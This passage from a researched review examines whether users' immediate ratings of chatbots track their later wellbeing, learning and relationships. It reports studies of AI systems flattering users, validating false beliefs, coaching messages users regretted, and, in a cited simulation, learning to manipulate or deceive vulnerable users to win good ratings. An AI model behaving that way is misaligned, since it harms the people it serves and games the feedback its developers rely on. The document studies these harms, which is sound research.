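A few conversations showed signs that the potential had become real. The grading model flagged signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. It flagged no signs of distorted value judgments in the December conversations, but did flag some in the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because people may never notice the harm or may not return to the conversation to mention it.

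| What was distorted | Severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | above average | above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | above average | below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | above average | below average |

People who had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages written or coached by Claude often regretted it immediately. Some complained that Claude had made them do stupid things, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Most people who had adopted false beliefs kept them. Some thought the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and others thought a romantic interest secretly had feelings for them. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages and cancelled subscriptions, and some lost money or friends. Yet they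 thanked Claude for opening their eyes and still rated the conversations above average.

The contrast comes partly from how the study detects harm. For actions and value judgments, the signs often include expressions of regret or resentment, so low ratings are expected. For beliefs, the signs include expressions of conviction, which tend to go with high ratings. If someone sent a damaging message and never mentioned it again, the study does not count it as actual distortion.

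Even with this limitation, the comparison shows that retrospective endorsement, a person's later approval of how something affected her, would catch many of the regretted messages but would miss most of the false beliefs. If the woman rates the conversation only after her sister has replied, her rating reflects something closer to hindsight, but this helps only if she can recognize that things went badly and connect it with the advice. Someone whom a chatbot has persuaded that her colleagues are spying on her may remain a satisfied user for years, in which case OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction would not protect her.

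Sharma and colleagues also suggest a more charitable explanation for the high ratings, which is that people may have a robust desire to defer. Anthropic stresses that users were not passively manipulated. They asked what to do and whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. Deference is not harmful in itself, since patients defer to doctors and children to parents. Someone who wants a decision made for her may be right to approve when a chatbot makes it. If so, a thumbs-up reflects a real preference about who should decide, and need not involve a mistake about the future. The regretted messages are evidence against this explanation, but they are few, and the data do not show how many people sent such messages and were glad they had.

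Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The study does not attribute the rise to any particular model. The rise continued over several months, and the people giving feedback may have changed or grown more willing to discuss their troubles. Anthropic states that sycophancy has been declining across generations of Claude, so a rise in sycophancy is not an obvious explanation.

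### What a reward model does with the same choice

Developers do not have to train on raw thumbs ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user message, such as a dubious belief or a plea to be told what to do, that invited a disempowering response. They kept the 360 that most reliably drew such a response from a smaller model told to validate and direct the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 responses to each conversation. The researchers selected the response that the reward model scored highest from larger and larger samples of these, as Shapira and colleagues did in their test of sycophancy.

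Stronger selection by the reward model did not much change the share of disempowering responses. For comparison, the researchers simulated one reward model that always picked a disempowering response when one was available and another that always avoided them. The real reward model behaved like neither. On these prompts, then, optimizing for its scores would do little to protect or undermine users' empowerment. The average could still hide a preference for disempowering responses to some requests and against them for others.

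Sharma and colleagues give four pairs of responses in which the reward model scored the one they class as disempowering higher. In one pair, an overwhelmed person who has not eaten by one in the afternoon asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". The first response orders the person to stop work and eat, and scores 0.838. The second also recommends eating first, but adds that the person knows their own situation better, and scores −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they imply that 73% of raters would prefer the first response. For a pair about a roommate who pays bills late, the figure for the disempowering response is 60%.

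The researchers chose these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs do not show how often such preferences occur. They also make the label "disempowering" look questionable, since a person too hungry to think may be well served by a plain instruction to eat. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their AI grader was noisy and sometimes rated two responses with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

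Even so, the reward model favoured disempowering responses less than would be expected from the users' ratings. Similarly, OpenAI's primary reward signal restrained sycophancy until the company added the thumbs ratings. How much harm immediate feedback does therefore depends heavily on which judgments a developer collects and what it combines them with.

### Do raters prefer agreement, or just correct agreement?

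The best-known evidence that raters reward sycophancy is from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which found that, other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs. The researchers analysed the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train its models to be helpful. They described each pair of responses by 23 features, including whether a response matched those beliefs, and fitted a statistical model that predicted the rater's choice from these features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly in comparisons it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

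But users are often right, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, try to separate justified agreement from sycophancy. The researchers, mostly at Meta, had an AI model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate. They used it to grade 41,783 interactions from three collections of human judgments: data from Anthropic's paid raters in 2022; Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from members of the public on responses to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which recruits raters in five countries to study differences in values.

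The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters chose the more agreeable response, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested claims about morality or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
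| Invalid claims about morality or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters only weakly prefer agreement, and that this preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This revises the simple version of the 2023 finding, that raters teach models to flatter because they generally like flattery. In all three collections, the two responses most often agreed with the user to the same degree.

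The figures are less reassuring for personal advice. The largest margin in the table is in Chatbot Arena, for invalid claims about morality or relationships, a category that would include a one-sided account of a family quarrel. Chatbot Arena's margin also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas the margin in Anthropic's data fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Chatbot Arena voters were judging answers to their own questions, so the result is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are more inclined to reward agreement with themselves. However, the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, any of which could have contributed to the result.

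When one response agreed with the user more than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Heavy optimization can turn even a preference of that size into a strong habit of agreeing if the reward model learns to reward agreement itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that raters may reward agreement with many valid claims for good reasons, but the reward model may learn from this that agreement is good in general.

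### How much does training add?

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train chat models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An average over all users, such as an A/B test result, could easily miss this. The simulation shows that models can learn to manipulate users when doing so improves their ratings, but it does not show how many real users would respond in the same way.

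The same kind of pressure can arise when an AI model rates the responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic responses. Claude Opus wrote the rubrics from instructions that did not mention sycophancy, but the one for social harmony still rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on a rubric that emphasized the value and another on a rubric that emphasized its opposite.

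After 1,000 training steps, copies trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the others, and the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. It had grown steadily, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250 and 1.7 after 500, as one would expect if optimization amplifies a small bias in the reward. The final difference of three points is modest, given that the researchers had selected these values to produce an effect. Rubrics for randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

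*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the idea that raters cause sycophancy. It examines three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. It tests for sycophancy in three ways: whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it sides with the user's stated opinions, and whether it validates people who ask for advice or describe a conflict.

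Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons of responses. Once the models had learned to imitate example responses, their sycophancy scores were at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. On the test of advice and conflicts, imitation raised the average score from 47% to 78%. Preference training then raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after imitation, 11.7 points in how often OLMo 3 sided with users' opinions, came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check.

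Some of these models had little room to become more sycophantic. SmolLM3, for example, already sided with the user's opinion 92% of the time before preference training. Preference training could have lowered that rate but did not. A developer who wants a less sycophantic model therefore has to examine the example responses as well as the ratings.

A model's sycophancy also depends on the information it has about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models without training them further, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before each question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini. OpenAI had also observed that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

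The results of Yang and colleagues cast doubt on the broader claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in chat models, but they do not contradict OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update. OpenAI added a new signal, taken from users' ratings, to the training of a model that already had other safeguards, and none of the three small models went through anything similar.

Yang and colleagues also note that raters' preferences may have shaped the small models before their own preference training began. Many of the study's example responses came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. In a preliminary check, the researchers found that a separate collection of human preference data activated the small models' internal representation of sycophancy less than the study's training examples did. They could not trace the influence directly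 because the developers of the commercial models have not published their training data.

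## What happens when people take advice and company from AI for weeks?

Developers can learn from a thumbs-up what someone thought of a conversation, but usually not how that person got on afterwards. Several research teams have now recorded both for the same people by asking them to rate a chatbot after talking to it and, separately, asking about their friendships, loneliness and mood, in some cases for weeks. Most of these studies are randomised trials, which assign people to versions of a chatbot by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the versions.

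The trials often express such differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.20, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group 56% of the time. If d is 0.50, the figure is 64%.

### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments that resemble the case of the woman and her sister. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute in which members of a Reddit forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, then read an AI response that either endorsed the narrator's behaviour or sided with the forum. They answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict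 of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

After the live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour, a drop of 10%, compared with 28% in the experiment with invented disputes. Yet in both experiments participants rated the sycophantic responses about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. These figures are from the October 2025 preprint of the paper, which *Science* published in 2026.

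Approval and willingness to make peace therefore moved in opposite directions. If making peace was the better course, the covariance between score and delayed good was negative. It is uncertain whether making peace was better in the live experiment, because the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Participants also stated only an intention, minutes after the conversation, and the researchers did not check whether they acted on it in the following week.

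Cheng and colleagues also examined why agreement might have this effect. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and considered that person's point of view even less often. A woman who spends eight rounds discussing her grievance against her sister may have thought less about her sister by the end.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative study of longer use, with five experiments and 3,075 participants. In one short experiment, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would value. They wanted understanding and care much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77), but wanted practical advice equally from both. In another, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral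 chatbot. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for recognising their strengths (d = 0.73), but no higher for information. The sycophantic chatbot thus gave people more of the support they mostly look for in friends and family.

For the three-week trial, the researchers recruited American adults who matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about relationships, careers or habits. The researchers chose situations in which the person had done or was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most harm there. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and differed only in how they treated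 the user's views. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with users by default, the neutral version's replies needed a second pass to remove validating phrases.

Session after session, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt better understood, found the conversations more helpful, and ended them in a better mood than people who used either of the other two chatbots. The table compares them with users of the neutral chatbot on other measures.

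| Outcome | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close people over the AI as a source of advice | 0.19 smaller | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
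| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They saw as much of their friends and family as the neutral group did. Ibrahim and colleagues think they were less satisfied because they compared the people in their lives with the chatbot. The neutral group felt better understood by those people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and in the researchers' statistical analysis the smaller gap accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. In a separate experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with one of the chatbots, then predicted how talking to a confidant of their choice would go. Those who had used the sycophantic one expected to need more effort to make themselves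 understood (d = 0.18) and felt less need to discuss the matter further (d = 0.26).

The drop in satisfaction needs to be replicated before people rely on it heavily. The researchers had named four primary outcomes in advance, and only the preference for AI advice showed an effect. They had listed social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The sycophantic chatbot also did not leave people in worse emotional health than the others did. The result compares an agreeable style with a neutral one, so it does not show whether talking to chatbots at all made people more or less content with their friends.

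Another possible explanation was that complaining to a sycophantic chatbot lowered people's opinion of the person they complained about, but a further experiment with 1,099 people did not support this. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. This is also relevant to Cheng and colleagues' experiment with invented disputes, which compared flattery with a response that took the other side. Part of the difference in their results may therefore come from the criticism. However, raters often face the same contrast, when one response endorses what the user did and the other objects to it.

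In the last of the five experiments, another 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to cite useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

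This procedure closely resembles how developers collect preference data for training, and the answers suggest that people's choice depends on the question. The same people might choose a different chatbot if a developer asked them which one gave the most objective advice.

### Liking at first, and liking after a month

If immediate ratings mislead, people should rate the same thing differently later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots made to act like friends. They adjusted Llama 3.1 70B, a freely available model, with a "steering vector", a set of numbers added to a model's internal activations while it runs to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait here was relationship-seeking, which included jokes, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things, and signs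 of investment in the user. They set its strength at five levels, from cold and formal to very warm.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to their assigned version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed personal and emotional matters and half debated government policy. All participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 after every conversation.

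In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the formal ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the formal ones rose by 0.19. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences of the kind developers use in training systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking in the long run.

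The warm versions were still ahead after a month, so a developer who waited four weeks to collect ratings would have found a weaker preference for the same behaviour. At the same rate of change, the lead would have disappeared after about eleven more sessions, but nobody measured whether it did. Participants rated the two kinds of chatbot equally helpful throughout. Warmth made conversations more appealing without persuading people that they were more useful, whereas in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, agreement also raised ratings of helpfulness. Appeal peaked at a moderate level of warmth and was lower for the most extreme version, so immediate ratings favoured warmth only up to a point.

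Participants' attachment to the chatbot grew while their liking for it fell. Each week they reported how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, and this sadness rose in all groups, fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. The relationship-seeking versions also raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points out of 100. Of all participants, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a formal one. The largest group, 45%, came to both like and want the chatbot more.

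Growing attachment need not be bad. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good human relationships while the bond deepens. They worry because participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by and gained no lasting benefit. Conversations with the warm versions temporarily improved mood by 2.5 points more than conversations with the formal versions, but this advantage shrank over time. After a month, the two groups did not differ in emotional health or in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so a sizeable benefit or harm is very unlikely.

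On the measures of health, the covariance between rating and later benefit was close to zero, so training on these ratings would neither improve people's health nor damage it. One result differs from the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, where participants with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt slightly better understood as the weeks passed. The two trials used different models, topics and questions, and it is not clear which of these explains the difference.

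The subject of conversation had a small effect of its own. People who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than people who debated policy. A comparison with 1,506 people who had talked to a chatbot only once suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and that the debates did some good. This evidence is weaker because people were not randomly assigned to the one-conversation study.

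### Advice that people follow

Taking a chatbot's advice shows more confidence in it than pressing a feedback button. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and reported what they had done.

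Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the advice. People were nearly as willing to follow it when the stakes were high, and even among those with the most severe problems, 62% did so. The 75.6% figure should be discounted somewhat, because 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice. Some participants may have counted a small suggestion or something they would have done anyway. The difference of 16 percentage points between the groups is a better measure of how much people acted on personal advice in particular.

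The advice had no lasting effect on general well-being compared with a chat about hobbies, and people who had discussed a problem felt somewhat worse immediately after the conversation. So people approved of the advice strongly enough to act on it, but did not benefit by this measure. But one conversation is a small intervention, and a measure of general well-being can miss specific improvements. A woman might follow good advice and make up with her sister, yet still give much the same answers to a questionnaire about her life. The control group also had twenty minutes of friendly conversation, so the trial does not compare the advice with no conversation or with a friend's opinion.

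When the researchers gave the chatbot details about the participant, 77.7% of participants followed its advice, compared with 73.6% without those details. Participants with the personalised chatbot also reported higher well-being later, so in this comparison the version that people trusted more also served them better. A second model checked every reply to screen out dangerous advice, and the researchers estimate that 0.09% of replies might have been harmful without this check.

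Personal information seemed to add less in a five-day trial at Google DeepMind. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of their survey answers, or one that knew nothing about them. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Ratings from a first session would not show such changes, whatever the chatbot knew about the user. Asking an AI for advice could also change how willing people were to ask other people.

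### Do companions make people less lonely?

When people want company from an AI, their approval may be a good sign that it helps them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) that talking to an AI companion, an app that offers conversation for its own sake, relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing did not. In another study, a companion reduced loneliness over a week. The companions appeared to help mainly because people felt heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot performed.

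Participants had also underestimated how much the companion would help, which shows that people's forecasts of a chatbot's benefits can be too low. App reviews that mentioned loneliness tended to have higher ratings. If the reviewers were in fact less lonely, their ratings reflected a real benefit.

That benefit looks larger or smaller depending on what the AI is compared with. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of this research, describes an experiment in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer. The comparison somewhat favoured the humans, because the peers had met briefly face to face and the chatbot may not have stored earlier conversations. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people felt better after talking to a chatbot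 than after writing in a journal, especially about something unpleasant, but leaves open whether the improvement lasts.

Some benefits may last when developers set out to produce them. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run at several institutions, of Flourish, an app based on research into well-being. When asked about their experience with the app, 58% of participants mentioned better overall well-being without prompting. The researchers call their results preliminary. The results also come from a product with a therapeutic purpose, so they provide little evidence about assistants that learned how to respond from general raters.

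Surveys of people who already use AI companions are less encouraging. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and analysed 464,687 messages that 237 of them donated. Users who named companionship as their main purpose reported lower well-being, particularly if they used the service intensively or confided a lot in it. Overall, however, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. Purpose therefore seemed to matter more than amount of use, although purpose was hard to determine, since only 11.8% named companionship as their main one but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner".

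*Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the study. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) is stronger than a single survey can support. People with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, and they also tend to be unhappier. The researchers adjusted for the size of each person's social network, but they could not adjust for every reason an unhappy person might turn to an AI companion.

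### Two weeks without ChatGPT

Trials that give people a chatbot cannot easily reproduce the habits of someone who has used one for years. In one such trial, a four-week experiment that Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with chatbots. The team tracked loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, and expected the effects to vary with a person's character and reasons for using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that introducing AI to people shows only what happens to new users. They instead paid established users to stop.

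The 625 participants were Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked for messages sent from other devices. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

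People who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also met more people in person and felt better supported, and they worked as many hours as before. Two weeks after the ban ended, those who answered a follow-up survey were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also felt more competent and more in charge of their lives, effects that had not appeared at the end of the ban. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not change. In their own accounts, 41.5% described better social lives, 42.3% noticed little or no change and 8.8% found things worse or mixed. Some had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT.

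The effect is small, and the evidence for it has weaknesses. The team designed the study to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. The estimate was well below that and only just significant, and such estimates tend to be too high. Participants knew they had given up AI and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The study was completed by 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6. Zhao and colleagues obtained similar estimates when they corrected for this difference in completion. Participants were also willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people who rely on it most may have declined to take part.

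If the result holds up, it describes a harm that no rater could find in a response. A recipe from ChatGPT can be excellent and deserve its high rating, but the user misses the conversation she would have had if she had called her mother for one instead. A capable assistant trained by some other method might have the same effect, as with the cancer specialists' loss of skill.

The finding is compatible with that of De Freitas and colleagues. A person may well feel less lonely spending an evening with an AI companion than with YouTube, and still have fewer occasions to speak to anyone after months of turning to an assistant for small things. Abstainers who had had their ChatGPT accounts longer gained more from the break, but those who spent more time on it each day did not. That would make sense if the benefit depends on how far a person has stopped asking other people.

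### From a chatbot's style to its training

None of these trials compared training methods. Ibrahim and colleagues changed a chatbot's instructions, and Kirk and colleagues altered a model's activations. These methods isolate the effect of agreement or warmth better than retraining would, since retraining changes many things at once. But the trials don't show how much agreement or warmth immediate feedback produces, so they don't show how much of any harm a different kind of feedback would prevent.

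Tests of existing models show that the trials used realistic levels of sycophancy and relationship-seeking. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts in which other members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. The sycophantic chatbot in their live experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model's score was a little over halfway between that of the unsteered Llama and the level participants found most appealing.

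If developers were optimizing for short-term preferences, as Kirk and colleagues suggest they are, one would expect a drift toward the point of greatest appeal. One would also expect it if developers simply gave their products a friendly personality or had new models imitate example responses. Such imitation is how the small models that Yang and colleagues examined acquired most of their sycophancy.

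Almost every effect in the trials is small, and an individual user could hardly notice a loss of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that such effects matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is true, but the same is true of benefits, such as the better mood people were in after each conversation with the sycophantic chatbot.

It is also unsafe to extrapolate from the trends, because one could project either serious harm after two years or a novelty that wears off. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the shift toward AI advice appeared early and then held steady. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of warmth faded while attachment rose. Among Zhao and colleagues' participants, the gains in competence and autonomy emerged only after the two weeks had ended.

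*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and followed up about a year later, when only 439 responded, 108 of whom no longer used chatbots. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the dropouts, but users were not randomly assigned to keep or give up a companion, and some may have stopped because they had made friends.

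## Can learners tell whether AI help is teaching them anything?

Skill is the easiest delayed benefit to measure. If a student can solve an equation without help on Friday, and could not on Monday, she has learned something, whatever she thought of the lessons in between. A researcher can therefore compare her rating of the lessons with her score on a later test. Universities have asked students to rate their teachers for decades, so some of the best evidence predates chatbots.

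### Professors whom students rate highly

Ratings and later results are hard to compare at most universities because students choose their courses. Keen students may pick demanding professors and then do well for reasons unrelated to the teaching. At the US Air Force Academy, students cannot choose their professors in core courses. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. The academy randomly assigned students to introductory calculus sections, which all had the same syllabus and exams. Professors divided the marking by question, so none could raise their own students' grades much by marking leniently. Every student then had to take more advanced courses that relied on calculus.

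This showed how well each calculus professor's students did in calculus and how well the same students did in the later courses. Carrell and West compared both measures with the professor's average evaluations, using rank correlations, which range from 1 (identical rankings) to −1 (reversed rankings). Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to have better evaluations (0.36), but those whose students did well in the later courses tended to have worse ones (−0.31). The professor who ranked last for results in the later courses ranked sixth for evaluations and seventh for results in calculus.

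In the terms used for chat models, the covariance between the rating and the delayed good was negative. But the effects were small, as a professor one standard deviation better than average changed a student's later marks by about 5% of a standard deviation. Carrell and West can only guess at the cause. Senior professors' students did worse in calculus but better afterwards. Less experienced professors may therefore have taught closely to the exam, which all professors saw in advance, while senior professors covered the ideas more broadly.

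The calculus exam was no better a guide than the evaluations. Professors' rankings on the two measures of achievement were strongly negatively correlated (−0.68), although the covariance estimated directly from students' marks was not statistically significant. An administrator who rewarded exam results instead of student evaluations would have favoured many of the same professors. A test shows what someone has learned only if it comes late enough, or differs enough from what she practised.

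### Why effort feels like failure

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) reports a more tightly controlled comparison with 149 physics students at Harvard. In one version of a class, the instructor gave a polished lecture and solved the example problems while students filled in the answers. In the other, students first tried the same problems in small groups, and the instructor then gave the same solutions. Each student attended one class of each kind, on different topics, and the two instructors swapped methods for the second class. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class", then took a 12-question test.

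After the active class, students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. The test came straight after the survey, so they had already learned more when they filled in the survey but had not noticed. Asking them a week later would have helped only if something in that week, such as a test result, had shown them what they knew.

In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 found the active class disjointed, and many described frustration or confusion. They seem to have taken the struggle as a sign that they were learning badly. A fluent lecture made students feel they were learning well, because following an argument feels much like being able to produce it. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning more accurately.

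The psychologist Robert Bjork uses the term "desirable difficulties" for obstacles that slow learners down but improve what they retain. A student who does ten problems that all need the same method soon works quickly and makes few mistakes, but she doesn't practise choosing a method, which she will have to do in an exam. If she mixes several types of problem, she works more slowly and makes more mistakes, but she practises that choice. Recalling an answer works better than rereading it for a similar reason, and so does spreading practice over several days, which gives her time to forget a little and retrieve the answer again. In each case she learns more but performs worse during practice, and her performance is what she can observe. A difficulty is desirable only if she can overcome it. Problems far beyond her and muddled explanations waste her time, so a chatbot does not become a better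 teacher simply by being less helpful.

Learners' judgments are of some use. Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed that students liked the active classes and felt that they learned from them, but felt even better about a very polished lecture. In a later course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start of term explaining why fluency can mislead. By the end, over 65% of students reported that their view of active learning had improved. In another crossover trial, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt that they learned more in the active class than in the lecture. They already had degrees and had completed a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges.

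A chatbot that sets out a complete solution in clear steps is much like the polished lecture. If students rate it as they rated the lecture, they will rate full solutions above hints, even when the hints would teach them more.

### Practising with a chatbot, then taking an exam without one

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this kind of help on nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. They reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025. The experiment had four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's mathematics, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had one of two chatbots that ran on GPT‑4. GPT Base was a plain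 chatbot much like ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had input from teachers and instructions to guide students with hints.

GPT Base raised students' grades during practice by 48%, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, which students took without a chatbot, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. Students had tried to use GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

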